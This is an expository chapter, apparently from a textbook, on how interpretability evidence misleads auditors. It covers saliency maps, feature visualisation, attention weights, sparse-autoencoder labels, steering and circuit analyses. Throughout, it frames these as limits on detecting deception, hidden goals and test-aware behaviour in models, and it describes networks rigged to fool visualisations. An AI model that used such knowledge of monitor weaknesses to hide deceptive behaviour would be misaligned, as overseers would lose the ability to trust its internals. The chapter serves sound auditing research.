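A heat map can depend on a network's weights and still mark the wrong pixels. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) tests for this with a network trained to tell cats from automobiles, using training images in which every automobile had a small white marker in the top-left corner. The network learned to rely on the marker, scoring 98% on marked test images and 63% on clean ones. On marked images, the brightest point of the heat map fell on the marker 96% of the time for a plain saliency map and 100% of the time for Grad-CAM. On clean images, it still fell in the empty corner 56% of the time for the plain saliency map and 92% of the time for Grad-CAM.

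An auditor who looked at one plain map of a clean image would have had little better than an even chance of seeing the problem. If she had recorded where the brightest point fell in a hundred such maps, the corner would have stood out. The experimenters also had the advantage of knowing where to look, which auditors usually lack.

Researchers can also score maps against the outline of the object in the image, but this assumes that the network uses the object. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that a network may rely on the background, in which case an accurate map would score poorly. Scores based on deleting or blurring pixels avoid that assumption, but *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, reports that they are sensitive to the size of the regions changed, what replaces those regions, and whether researchers track the score of the predicted class or the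 true class.

Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a heat map that always marked the centre would beat a random one. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) therefore argues for comparing heat maps with the best trivial baseline. It reports a negative result for heat maps on detectors of AI-generated images, but limits the finding to that task because several methods have beaten a random baseline on ordinary object recognition.

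### Synthetic images of what excites a unit

To make a feature visualisation, a researcher starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels in whatever direction raises the unit's activation a(x). The goal is an image that maximises

a(x) − λR(x)

where R penalises unnatural-looking images and λ sets how strongly. Without such constraints the result usually looks like noise. Part of what makes the finished picture look meaningful therefore comes from the researcher's choice of constraints.

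If these pictures explain a unit, people who have seen them should be able to predict its behaviour. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed participants synthetic images for a unit and asked which of two photographs would activate it strongly. Participants were right 82% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They were right 92% of the time when they instead saw ordinary photographs that strongly activated the unit.

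*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested supporters' claim that feature visualisation isolates what causes a unit to activate, whereas a photograph of a dog's eye usually includes the rest of the dog. Each of 323 online participants saw two copies of a photograph, with a square covering a different part of each, and chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more. Accuracy was about 67% with synthetic images from feature visualisation, 66–67% with other kinds of reference image, and 60% with none. Always choosing the copy that left the main object uncovered would have scored 63%.

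*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports a larger study, with more than 130,000 responses covering 767 units in nine vision models. It found that none of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every model when the test photographs were the ones that activated each unit most and least in all of ImageNet. When the researchers used slightly less extreme test photographs on two of the models, from around the 99th percentile, accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell close to chance with synthetic images. Most of a unit's activations in ordinary use are less extreme still.

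Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a developer could make feature visualisations show almost anything. They started with one unit that responds to feathers and another that responds to doughnuts. They added a small classifier that tells photographs from the synthetic images produced during visualisation, and a new unit that copies the feather unit on photographs and the doughnut unit on synthetic images. Visualising the new unit produces a doughnut, though on photographs it responds only to feathers. Doing this to every unit in the last layer of an image classifier reduced its accuracy from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different technique, they made all 512 units in one layer of another network produce nearly the same picture, with no loss of accuracy.

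They also found a problem in an unmodified network. At each layer, they compared the activations from photographs of a class, such as cats, with those from the feature visualisation for that class. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations from the "cat" visualisation differed from those for cat photographs about as much as the activations from photographs of other classes did. The visualisation still activated the final "cat" unit, but largely through different processing in the earlier layers.

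Geirhos and colleagues supported this with a proof. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1, and someone knows which images produce the highest and lowest values. If she guesses 0.5 for every other image, she is never wrong by more than 0.5. For neural networks in general, knowing those two images cannot guarantee a smaller error, because another network could have the same two extremes and behave very differently on other images. This is a worst-case result, and people in the experiments did learn something from the pictures. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it.

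Photographs are better references, but they can also mislead. In vision transformers, each part of the image can influence every other part. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) found that a feature is often active in a different place from the parts of the image that activate it. One feature seemed to stand for an open mouth, but it also needed eyes and a nose to activate.

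### Attention weights in text

A language model's attention mechanism gives each word a weight that determines how much it contributes to the next step of the computation. Researchers often use these weights as a ready-made heat map, colouring the words of a text by weight to explain an output.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often didn't correlate with gradient-based measures of importance. They also found very different weights that led to the same prediction, so a heat map could have highlighted quite different words for the same answer.

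In reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, argued that the conclusion depends on how one defines explanation, and that a fair test must consider the whole model. They proposed four tests, including a comparison with equal weights for every word and a measure of how much attention varies between training runs. Even when they could train a model to give the same predictions with different attention, the substitute weights did poorly on a simple diagnostic, which suggests the original weights held information the substitutes lacked. Jain and Wallace's result rules out treating attention as the only possible account of a prediction, but it doesn't show that attention is uninformative.

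*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) proposed using saliency methods, which were designed to rank input words, to avoid the dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. But saliency methods raise doubts of their own. A survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), described the debate about attention as unlikely to end soon.

### What a reviewer may infer from a picture

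Suppose a developer cites the lung-scan heat map described earlier as evidence that its model detects tumours. The reviewer should first compare it with a map from a copy of the model with random weights, because a tumour has edges and the heat-map method may only be tracing them. If the two maps differ, and covering the bright area lowers the model's score more than covering other areas of the same size, she can infer that the bright area affected the output on this scan. These results don't show that the model recognised a tumour there, or that it would use the same area on the next patient's scan.

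A heat map that looks wrong can be more useful than one that looks right. If it is brightest over a hospital's label in the corner of the image, a reviewer can cover the label and run the model again. If the diagnosis changes, that result refutes the claim that the model relies on anatomy, and the map is no longer needed as evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly concludes that such methods help with triage, debugging and initial auditing but can't by themselves explain a model's internal computation. A heat map over the words of a prompt therefore provides little evidence about whether a language model has a hidden goal, because it ranks the words by influence without showing what the model did with them.

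If none of the maps marks a label, the weight of that result depends on how often the method marks labels planted in similar scans. A feature visualisation deserves even less weight, particularly when the developer supplies both the model and the picture. The reviewer can treat it as a guess about what the unit detects and check that guess on photographs she chooses herself, including some that activate the unit only moderately.

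## Feature labels and their example texts

Researchers usually explain a language model's features with real texts that activate them. These texts resemble the inputs the model receives in use, which avoids one weakness of synthetic images. If a safety case cites a "deception" feature, the evidence is likely to be a list of such texts and a short label. Even if the list is accurate, the label may mislead a reviewer about when the feature is active, or whether the model learned it at all.

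### From activations to a label

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths z, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them:

z = σ(Ex + e)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices of learned numbers, e and b are learned constants, and σ sets most of the strengths to zero. Row j of E determines when feature j is active. Column j of D is the feature's direction, usually with its length fixed at 1. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the average, over many tokens, of

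‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum is the sparsity penalty, and a larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features for each token. BatchTopK SAEs keep the strongest across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold that each feature must pass. No part of the objective rewards a feature for representing a concept. Researchers hope that features will represent concepts anyway, because they expect the model to build each activation from a few concepts.

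In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) labelled their features in a typical way. For each feature, they collected up to 15 of the texts that activated it most strongly and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for a short description, such as "math expressions". They then gave a separate copy of GPT-4o-mini the description and 100 other texts. Half of these activated the feature, at varying strengths, and half were random texts that did not. The label's score was the share of texts that the second copy sorted correctly, so guessing would score 0.5.

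Other scores are based on single words. In "fuzzing", researchers give a model a text with some words marked, and the model predicts whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature. In "simulation", an older method that takes more compute, a model predicts the feature's strength at every word, and researchers correlate the predictions with the real values.

A test with equal numbers of active and inactive texts makes a label look more useful than it is. Suppose a label scores 0.90, with 45 of the 50 texts in each half classified correctly, and the feature is active on one in 1,000 ordinary texts. Among 100,000 ordinary texts, the label would fit 90 of the 100 that activate the feature and 9,990 that don't. More than 99% of the texts that fit the label would not activate the feature.

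### How labels go wrong

The top examples are a tiny and unusual sample. A feature active on 0.1% of tokens will be active 500,000 times in a corpus of 500 million tokens, so a label based on 15 texts reflects 0.003% of those activations. The 15 strongest examples might all be about lying, while at half that strength the feature responds to any kind of disagreement. A monitor with a low threshold would then flag disagreements as lying. Zimmermann and colleagues found the same weakness in image models.

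A label may also be too narrow or too broad. If the label is "lies about money" but the feature responds to all lies, the second reader will miss many of the active texts and the score will drop. A label that is too broad is harder to detect. If the label is "deception" but the feature responds only to perjury, the score drops only when the inactive texts include other kinds of deception, and random texts rarely do. To test for this, someone has to look for texts that fit the label and check whether the feature is active on them.

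Other faults come from the training objective. With a larger dictionary, an SAE may split one concept into several features, so that "dog" becomes "poodle", "terrier" and so on. An auditor who finds one of these features may mistake it for the whole concept.

Absorption is a worse problem for a monitor. Suppose the model represents a golden retriever by adding a "dog" direction and a "retriever" direction, each of length 1 and at right angles. An SAE with a feature for each would use both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. An SAE with a feature pointing midway between the two directions could reconstruct the same activation using only that feature at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The training objective therefore favors the single feature. The "dog" feature is then active on every dog except golden retrievers, and none of its top examples would show this exception. A "deception"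 feature could similarly fail to activate on false status reports if a narrower feature for those reports had absorbed it.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) cites earlier work that found absorption in SAEs trained on language models, and other work on "hedging", a distortion that arises when concepts tend to occur together. The features an SAE learns also depend on chance. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites a finding that training runs that differ only in random seed share about 30% of their features. If an auditor finds no feature for concealment in one SAE, a second training run might still produce one.

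### The same neuron on different texts

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that the texts that most activate a neuron depend heavily on which collection of texts is searched. They examined single neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the ones that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described events such as a wartime air battle. In the top sentences from novels, people took things out of pockets and briefcases. An analyst who saw only one of these collections would have given the neuron a clear label and had no reason to doubt it.

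To see how common this was, two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the study's four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues' main explanation is that similar sentences lie close together in activation space, and each collection occupies its own region. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be near each other and share a topic, even if the direction doesn't represent anything. Within a single collection, a given word did become steadily more or less common along a given neuron's direction in 23–30% of cases, but only 7.4% of cases showed a steady trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia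 passages.

SAE features are supposed to be cleaner than neurons, so fewer of them may change meaning between collections, but the result for random directions is more general. Annotators found patterns about as often for random directions as for neurons, so a pattern in the top texts has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for the claim that the direction has a special role in the model. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. For a safety case, one dataset should contain transcripts from the setting where the developer will use the model.

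### SAEs trained on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test to feature labels. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label them, and scored the labels by fuzzing.

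On the largest model, the label scores for the trained network and the random copies overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained network a new random vector each time a word occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation. The label scores then fell to about chance.

A possible explanation for the control result is that a random network still turns the word "Paris" into much the same vector every time. An SAE can learn a feature for that vector, and "the word Paris" will be an accurate label for it, although the network has learned nothing about Paris. Heap and colleagues offer two related hypotheses, that random networks preserve the sparse structure already in text, and that they add to it.

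The label scores did not reflect one difference between the SAEs. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. The spread grew in later layers of the trained network, as expected if later features are more abstract, but stayed low in the random copies, where many features were active on only one or a few words. A reviewer can use this check on a single feature. A "deception" feature active only on the word "lie" could have come from a random network, but one that responds to many different descriptions of deceit probably could not.

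Label scores have separated trained from random networks in some cases. Heap and colleagues found a larger gap on the smaller Pythia models, and they cite earlier work that found a clear difference on one-layer networks. Their paper was first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title attributes the problem to the metrics, which fits the evidence better.

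### Recovering features that researchers planted

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. In one dataset, all the features were equally common. In the other, meant to be more realistic, their frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to about 1 in 316,000.

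Each SAE had 3,200 features to learn and was set to use about 20 at a time, which matched the data exactly. Korznikov and colleagues counted a true feature as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. (The measure is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

| SAE type | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, varied frequencies |
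|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 9% |
| JumpReLU | 0.1% | 7% |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |

A Matryoshka SAE is trained so that its first few features can reconstruct the activation without the rest, which encourages those features to represent general concepts.

On the data with varied frequencies, the BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs still had an explained variance of 71%:

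explained variance = 1 − (mean squared reconstruction error) / (variance of the activations)

The SAEs recovered almost only the most common features. In this dataset, the most common 9% of features account for about 60% of all feature occurrences, so an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing nearly all of the rare features.

The February 2026 preprint of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Korznikov and colleagues, presented this as a failure of SAEs in general. Its abstract gave the 9% figure without qualification and concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The much better TopK results were in an appendix. The abstract published by the machine learning conference ICML is narrower. It reports that three of four SAE designs recovered 7–9% of the features and concludes that current metrics cannot establish that an SAE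 has learned meaningful features.

The narrower claim is easier to defend. TopK recovered nearly everything when frequencies were equal, so the information was there and the other designs failed to find it. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's success is an artefact of the simple data, but the other designs' failure could be too. The artificial features in their data were also independent of one another, unlike concepts in real text.

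SynthSAEBench uses a more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, some of them correlated and many arranged in hierarchies such as animal, dog and golden retriever. Of the five designs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried, Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best, despite poor reconstruction. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on the same benchmark, TopK did best and Matryoshka worst. The teams used different settings and measures of recovery, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK. No design in either study recovered the features perfectly, and in both studies reconstruction quality was a poor predictor of recovery.

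The 9% figure therefore depends heavily on the set-up. In Chanin's tests on SynthSAEBench, learned directions had an average cosine similarity between 0.56 and 0.79 with the true features they best matched. But those SAEs had only 4,096 features, so at least three quarters of the true features could not have a learned feature of their own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose that size because they believe SAEs for language models always have fewer features than the model does.

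SAEs are most likely to miss rare features, which is a serious problem for absence claims. A model that seldom acts on a hidden goal might represent that goal with a rare feature.

### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real activations, mainly from layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B model. They compared ordinary SAEs, each with 73,728 features, with three baselines in which part of the SAE could learn little or nothing:

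- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions are random and stay fixed. The encoder still learns when to activate them.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- **Frozen encoder:** the pattern that activates each feature is random and stays fixed. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

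If ordinary SAEs find the model's real features, they should do much better than these. Korznikov and colleagues compared the two on label scores and two other tests. In sparse probing, they picked the single feature that best separated, say, positive from negative reviews, and measured how accurately it classified new texts. In causal editing, they changed feature strengths to make the model place Paris in Japan, and checked whether it still gave French as the language spoken there.

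Their headline results put the baselines at 0.87 against 0.90 for label scores, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. No single baseline produced both the probing and the editing figure, as the results for BatchTopK SAEs show:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
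| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder also came close on labels, with a mean score of 0.88. Some of its features had abstract labels such as "words expressing kindness". The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7, though that is still a lot of plausible labels for features with random activation patterns.

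Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the probing results are largely due to the number of features available. Among tens of thousands of random features, a few will match any given concept by chance, and the test uses the best match. An auditor also selects the best match from many features when she searches a dictionary for one that looks like deception.

Several details weaken the claim that the baselines match trained SAEs. The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds. Each of its directions must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, but it can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept's true direction, far above the value of about 0.02 that is typical for two random directions in this space. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting point being close enough for its direction to match the concept exactly is below 1 in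 10³¹⁵, but this calculation doesn't cover partial matches. The encoder is also free to learn when each feature should be active.

The editing score can also hide differences. It averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.53 and the frozen decoder 0.49. The frozen decoder did no better than an edit with no effect, even though its score was close to the trained SAE's. One JumpReLU baseline that had collapsed, with an explained variance of zero and probing at chance, still scored 0.485. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73, well above 0.5, so it did match the trained SAE there.

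Trained SAEs clearly outperformed the baselines in some of the other tests. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, a trained JumpReLU SAE scored 0.81 on probing with one feature, compared with 0.74 for the best baseline.

### What a good label score shows

SAE researchers have reached similar conclusions about the metrics. Chanin, who develops SAEs and helped build the standard benchmark suite for them, audited six of the suite's tests in May 2026 and describes his audit as complementary to Korznikov and colleagues' work. He scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds to find the smallest difference one could trust in a single comparison, which was 0.016 for label scores and 0.035 for probing with one feature. By that standard, the difference between 0.87 and 0.90 on labels is probably real, but the difference between 0.69 and 0.72 on probing could be noise. These thresholds are only a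 rough guide because they come from a different SAE.

Chanin also checked some of the tests against artificial data with known features. Probing scores mostly rose with the true quality of the SAE but soon reached a ceiling. With 16 features per probe, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on the simplest tasks, although some matched the true features much better than others. A test that ablates features to remove a bias from a classifier did worse, ranking a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin could not check label scores this way, because the artificial features have no meaning for a label to describe. Researchers therefore have no direct evidence that a high label score goes with a correctly recovered feature.

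These results are averages over 100 or 200 randomly chosen features, and a weak metric does not mean that every feature is meaningless. A feature for the word "Paris" in a random network is active on "Paris", so its label is right. The label score measures whether the label describes when the feature is active, which is the second link in the auditor's argument. It provides little evidence for the first link, that the feature reflects something the model has learned. Korznikov and colleagues say their work is not a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm.

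A high average label score is therefore very weak evidence that an SAE captures the model's concepts, unless an SAE with frozen parts or one trained on a random network scores much lower on the same test. If the safety case relies on one feature, the reviewer needs that feature's score, broken down into hits and false alarms, because the dictionary could average 0.90 even if its "deception" label is wrong.

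### What steering adds

A researcher steers a model by adding a feature's direction to the activations, or by setting the feature's strength to a chosen value, while the model writes. If turning up the "deception" feature makes the model lie more often, the feature's direction can affect lying, which example texts alone cannot show. Removing the feature is more informative for a monitor that relies on it, because removal tests whether the feature contributes to the model's false reports.

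Steering with a feature doesn't establish what the feature means. A feature for fictional villains might also make the model lie more, because the model would start to write like a villain. Label quality is not much of a guide to steering either. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and found a rank correlation of about 0.30 between how well the SAEs' features could be labelled and how well they steered. Of two SAEs picked at random, the one with better labels would also steer better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest for SAEs with few active features and sometimes negative for those with many.

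Successful steering also does not prove that the model normally uses the direction. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues argued that changing a direction can produce the expected behaviour through an otherwise dormant pathway, which they called an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that this definition is too wide, because it also counts intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They attributed the examples found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their method. Both papers discussed directions found by a supervised search, but a direction from an SAE raises the same doubt.

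A simpler problem is that changing almost any feature may change the output. Matched-random baselines control for this. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* applied them to a small network that forecasts volatility in the stock options market. The usual methods found five families of concepts that were stable across training runs. The experimenters then patched the features for each family and compared the effects with those of patching randomly chosen features from the same SAE. Only one family, which describes how an option's strike price relates to the market price, had a larger effect than its random baseline, about 4.5 times as large. Simple probes could still recover several of the other concepts from the SAE's features, so the SAE had encoded information that the network did not appear to use.

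The auditor could run the same comparison on her "deception" feature. Suppose the model writes 40 false reports in 100 test runs, and 12 when she removes the feature. She should also remove, one at a time, a few hundred random features that are about as active on the same texts. If the number of false reports stays near 40 for nearly all of them, the effect is specific to her feature. If it often falls to 15 or so, the reports are sensitive to almost any disturbance, and the drop to 12 is no evidence that the feature has anything to do with deception.

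## Accounts of circuits

A circuit account describes the steps between a model's prompt and its output by naming the components involved and explaining what each one does. Removing a feature can show that it contributes to a model's false reports, but not how the model produces them. Because a circuit account makes more claims than a feature label, it gives a reviewer more to test, but it can also be wrong in more ways.

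### How researchers build an account

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-studied circuit, found in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The researchers chose a narrow task called indirect object identification. One example is the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Here the right next word is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. They generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

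A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Wang and colleagues measured the logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name. The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. A head copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced its direct contribution to the output with the one it makes on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how far the logit difference fell. They call this path patching. Three heads in the later layers caused a large drop. These heads attended mostly to "Mary", and further tests showed that they copy whatever name they attend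 to, so Wang and colleagues called them name movers. They then patched the heads that feed into the name movers, and the heads that feed into those, until they could tell the whole story:

1. Some heads notice that "John" has appeared before.
2. Four "S-inhibition" heads use this to turn the name movers' attention away from "John".
3. The name movers copy the remaining name to the output.

The full account has 26 heads in seven groups. Two heads push against the right answer, and others are backups. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their function. A researcher who had tested the name movers only by removing them might have concluded that they hardly mattered. Similarly, a developer who disables a circuit for lying could find that the model still lies through other components.

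The account also leaves out the MLP layers, which process each token separately between the attention layers. Wang and colleagues kept these layers running in all their tests of the circuit. When they removed every MLP layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit C in a model M. They ablate a head by replacing its output with its average output over sentences that contain three unrelated names. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when they ablate every head outside C, and let C∖K be the circuit without a set of components K.

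- **Faithfulness:** the circuit alone performs about as well as the whole model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** the circuit and the model still match after the same damage, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every K within C.
- **Minimality:** every component v matters, so for each v there is some K for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

A completeness test can detect an omission that a faithfulness test misses. Suppose a model has two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the correct answer. An account of only one would be perfectly faithful. But if a researcher removes that circuit from both the account and the model, the account has nothing left, while the model still answers correctly using the other circuit.

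The 26-head circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, or 13% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, so researchers usually describe it as 87% faithful. It passed the minimality test, though some heads contributed as little as 1% of the logit difference. Nobody can run the completeness test on every possible set of heads K, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole groups of heads, and sets that a search algorithm chose to make the gap as large as possible. The first two kinds gave small gaps. The search found a gap of 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's logit difference, and its sets mixed heads from several groups in ways that nobody could interpret.

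"Interpretability in the Wild" also reports scores for a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, but removing random sets of heads from both the circuit and the full model was enough to show that it was incomplete. A reviewer who looked only at faithfulness would have preferred it to the more complete circuit.

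### A score that depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices a researcher makes when testing a circuit. They include whether to cut whole components or single connections, what to put in place of the missing activations, and at which tokens to do it. Seven earlier studies had used seven different combinations. Miller and colleagues then scored Wang's circuit again with other choices:

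| Change to the original test | Share of the logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Cut connections instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Insert activations from another sentence instead of an average | Lower, though clearly so only for whole heads |
| Stop distinguishing between token positions | Lower |
| Take the average over more sentences | Higher |
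| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

A score above 100% means the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full model does. The result for connections is the most awkward for Wang and colleagues' account, which is about how particular heads connect.

Arithmetic explains the last row. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. The totals are equal, so the circuit recovers 100% overall. But it recovers 75% on one prompt and 200% on the other, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found similar scatter throughout the real data, including a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Errors in both directions therefore partly cancel in the average of 87%.

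Miller and colleagues also studied tiny models that researchers had compiled from a known program, where the true circuit should be beyond dispute. One program reports what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Replacing that connection's activations with those from another input therefore changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary, but setting them to zero breaks the program. Earlier work had scored three automatic search methods against the circuit that zeroing gives, although the methods themselves swapped in activations from other inputs, and all three seemed to miss part of the true circuit. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the circuit that swapping gives, all three recovered it perfectly.

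They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. When activations are set to zero, the circuit has to explain both how GPT-2 decides that a name comes next and how it picks the name, while with Wang's averages it has to explain only how GPT-2 picks the name. Suppose an auditor studies lying on prompts that are all obviously tests, and ablates with averages over those prompts. The ablation leaves intact the model's recognition that it is being tested, so the circuit she finds could be highly faithful and still omit the reason the model behaves differently in deployment.

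### Patches that open a dormant pathway

Researchers often look for the direction in a component's activations that carries some piece of information, and they test a candidate direction by patching along it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how such a patch can succeed with a direction that the model doesn't normally use.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and its output is

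0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only the third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and the second is connected to the output but is 0 for every input. In a run on 1, patching in the activation from a run on 5 along the direction halfway between the first two units changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 because the variation in the first unit has activated the second. Patching the third unit would have given the same output.

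Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They searched automatically for a direction that carries the order of the two names, first in an MLP layer that Wang and colleagues had found unimportant, then in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference. The patches were meant to make the model give the wrong name the higher logit, which it does on average when the reduction exceeds 100%.

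| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the MLP layer lost most of its effect when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of it that cannot influence the output. Patching the whole layer slightly helped the model give the right answer. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks.

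Wu and colleagues, who developed the search method, replied that the check for a disconnected part also rejects sound directions, such as the third unit in the copying network. With that unit's disconnected part removed, patching it from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. They also thought the 46.7% figure exaggerated the effect in GPT-2, because the patch changed the model's preferred name only 4.2% of the time. They read that result as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component can matter without changing the answer on its own, since several components often share a signal.

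The two groups dispute the word "illusion" but agree about this model. Wu and colleagues ran the search themselves and got a success rate of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. They also found that the information was spread over many heads. The two heads in that layer that Wang and colleagues singled out mattered most, but no single head was enough.

A reviewer can ask for the comparison in the table's last row without taking a side. If patching a "deception" direction changes the model's reports but patching the whole component doesn't, she shouldn't accept the first result as evidence that the model normally uses that direction.

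### Several circuits for one behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests single out one account. They trained networks small enough for them to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute XOR in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

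"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" reports 85 circuits in a small network trained to compute XOR, each of which reproduced the network's output perfectly. On average, the units in each circuit could be consistently read as logic gates in about 536 ways, giving more than 45,000 accounts of the same network. The paper also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for units that behaved like each algorithm's steps when patched. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network.

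As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit accounts per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These totals overstate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count two accounts as incompatible even if both accounts place the same algorithm in different units. Training a network on several tasks at once also reduced the number of accounts, at least up to four tasks, and language models learn many more. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not carry over to large models, but they think someone would have to show why it disappears.

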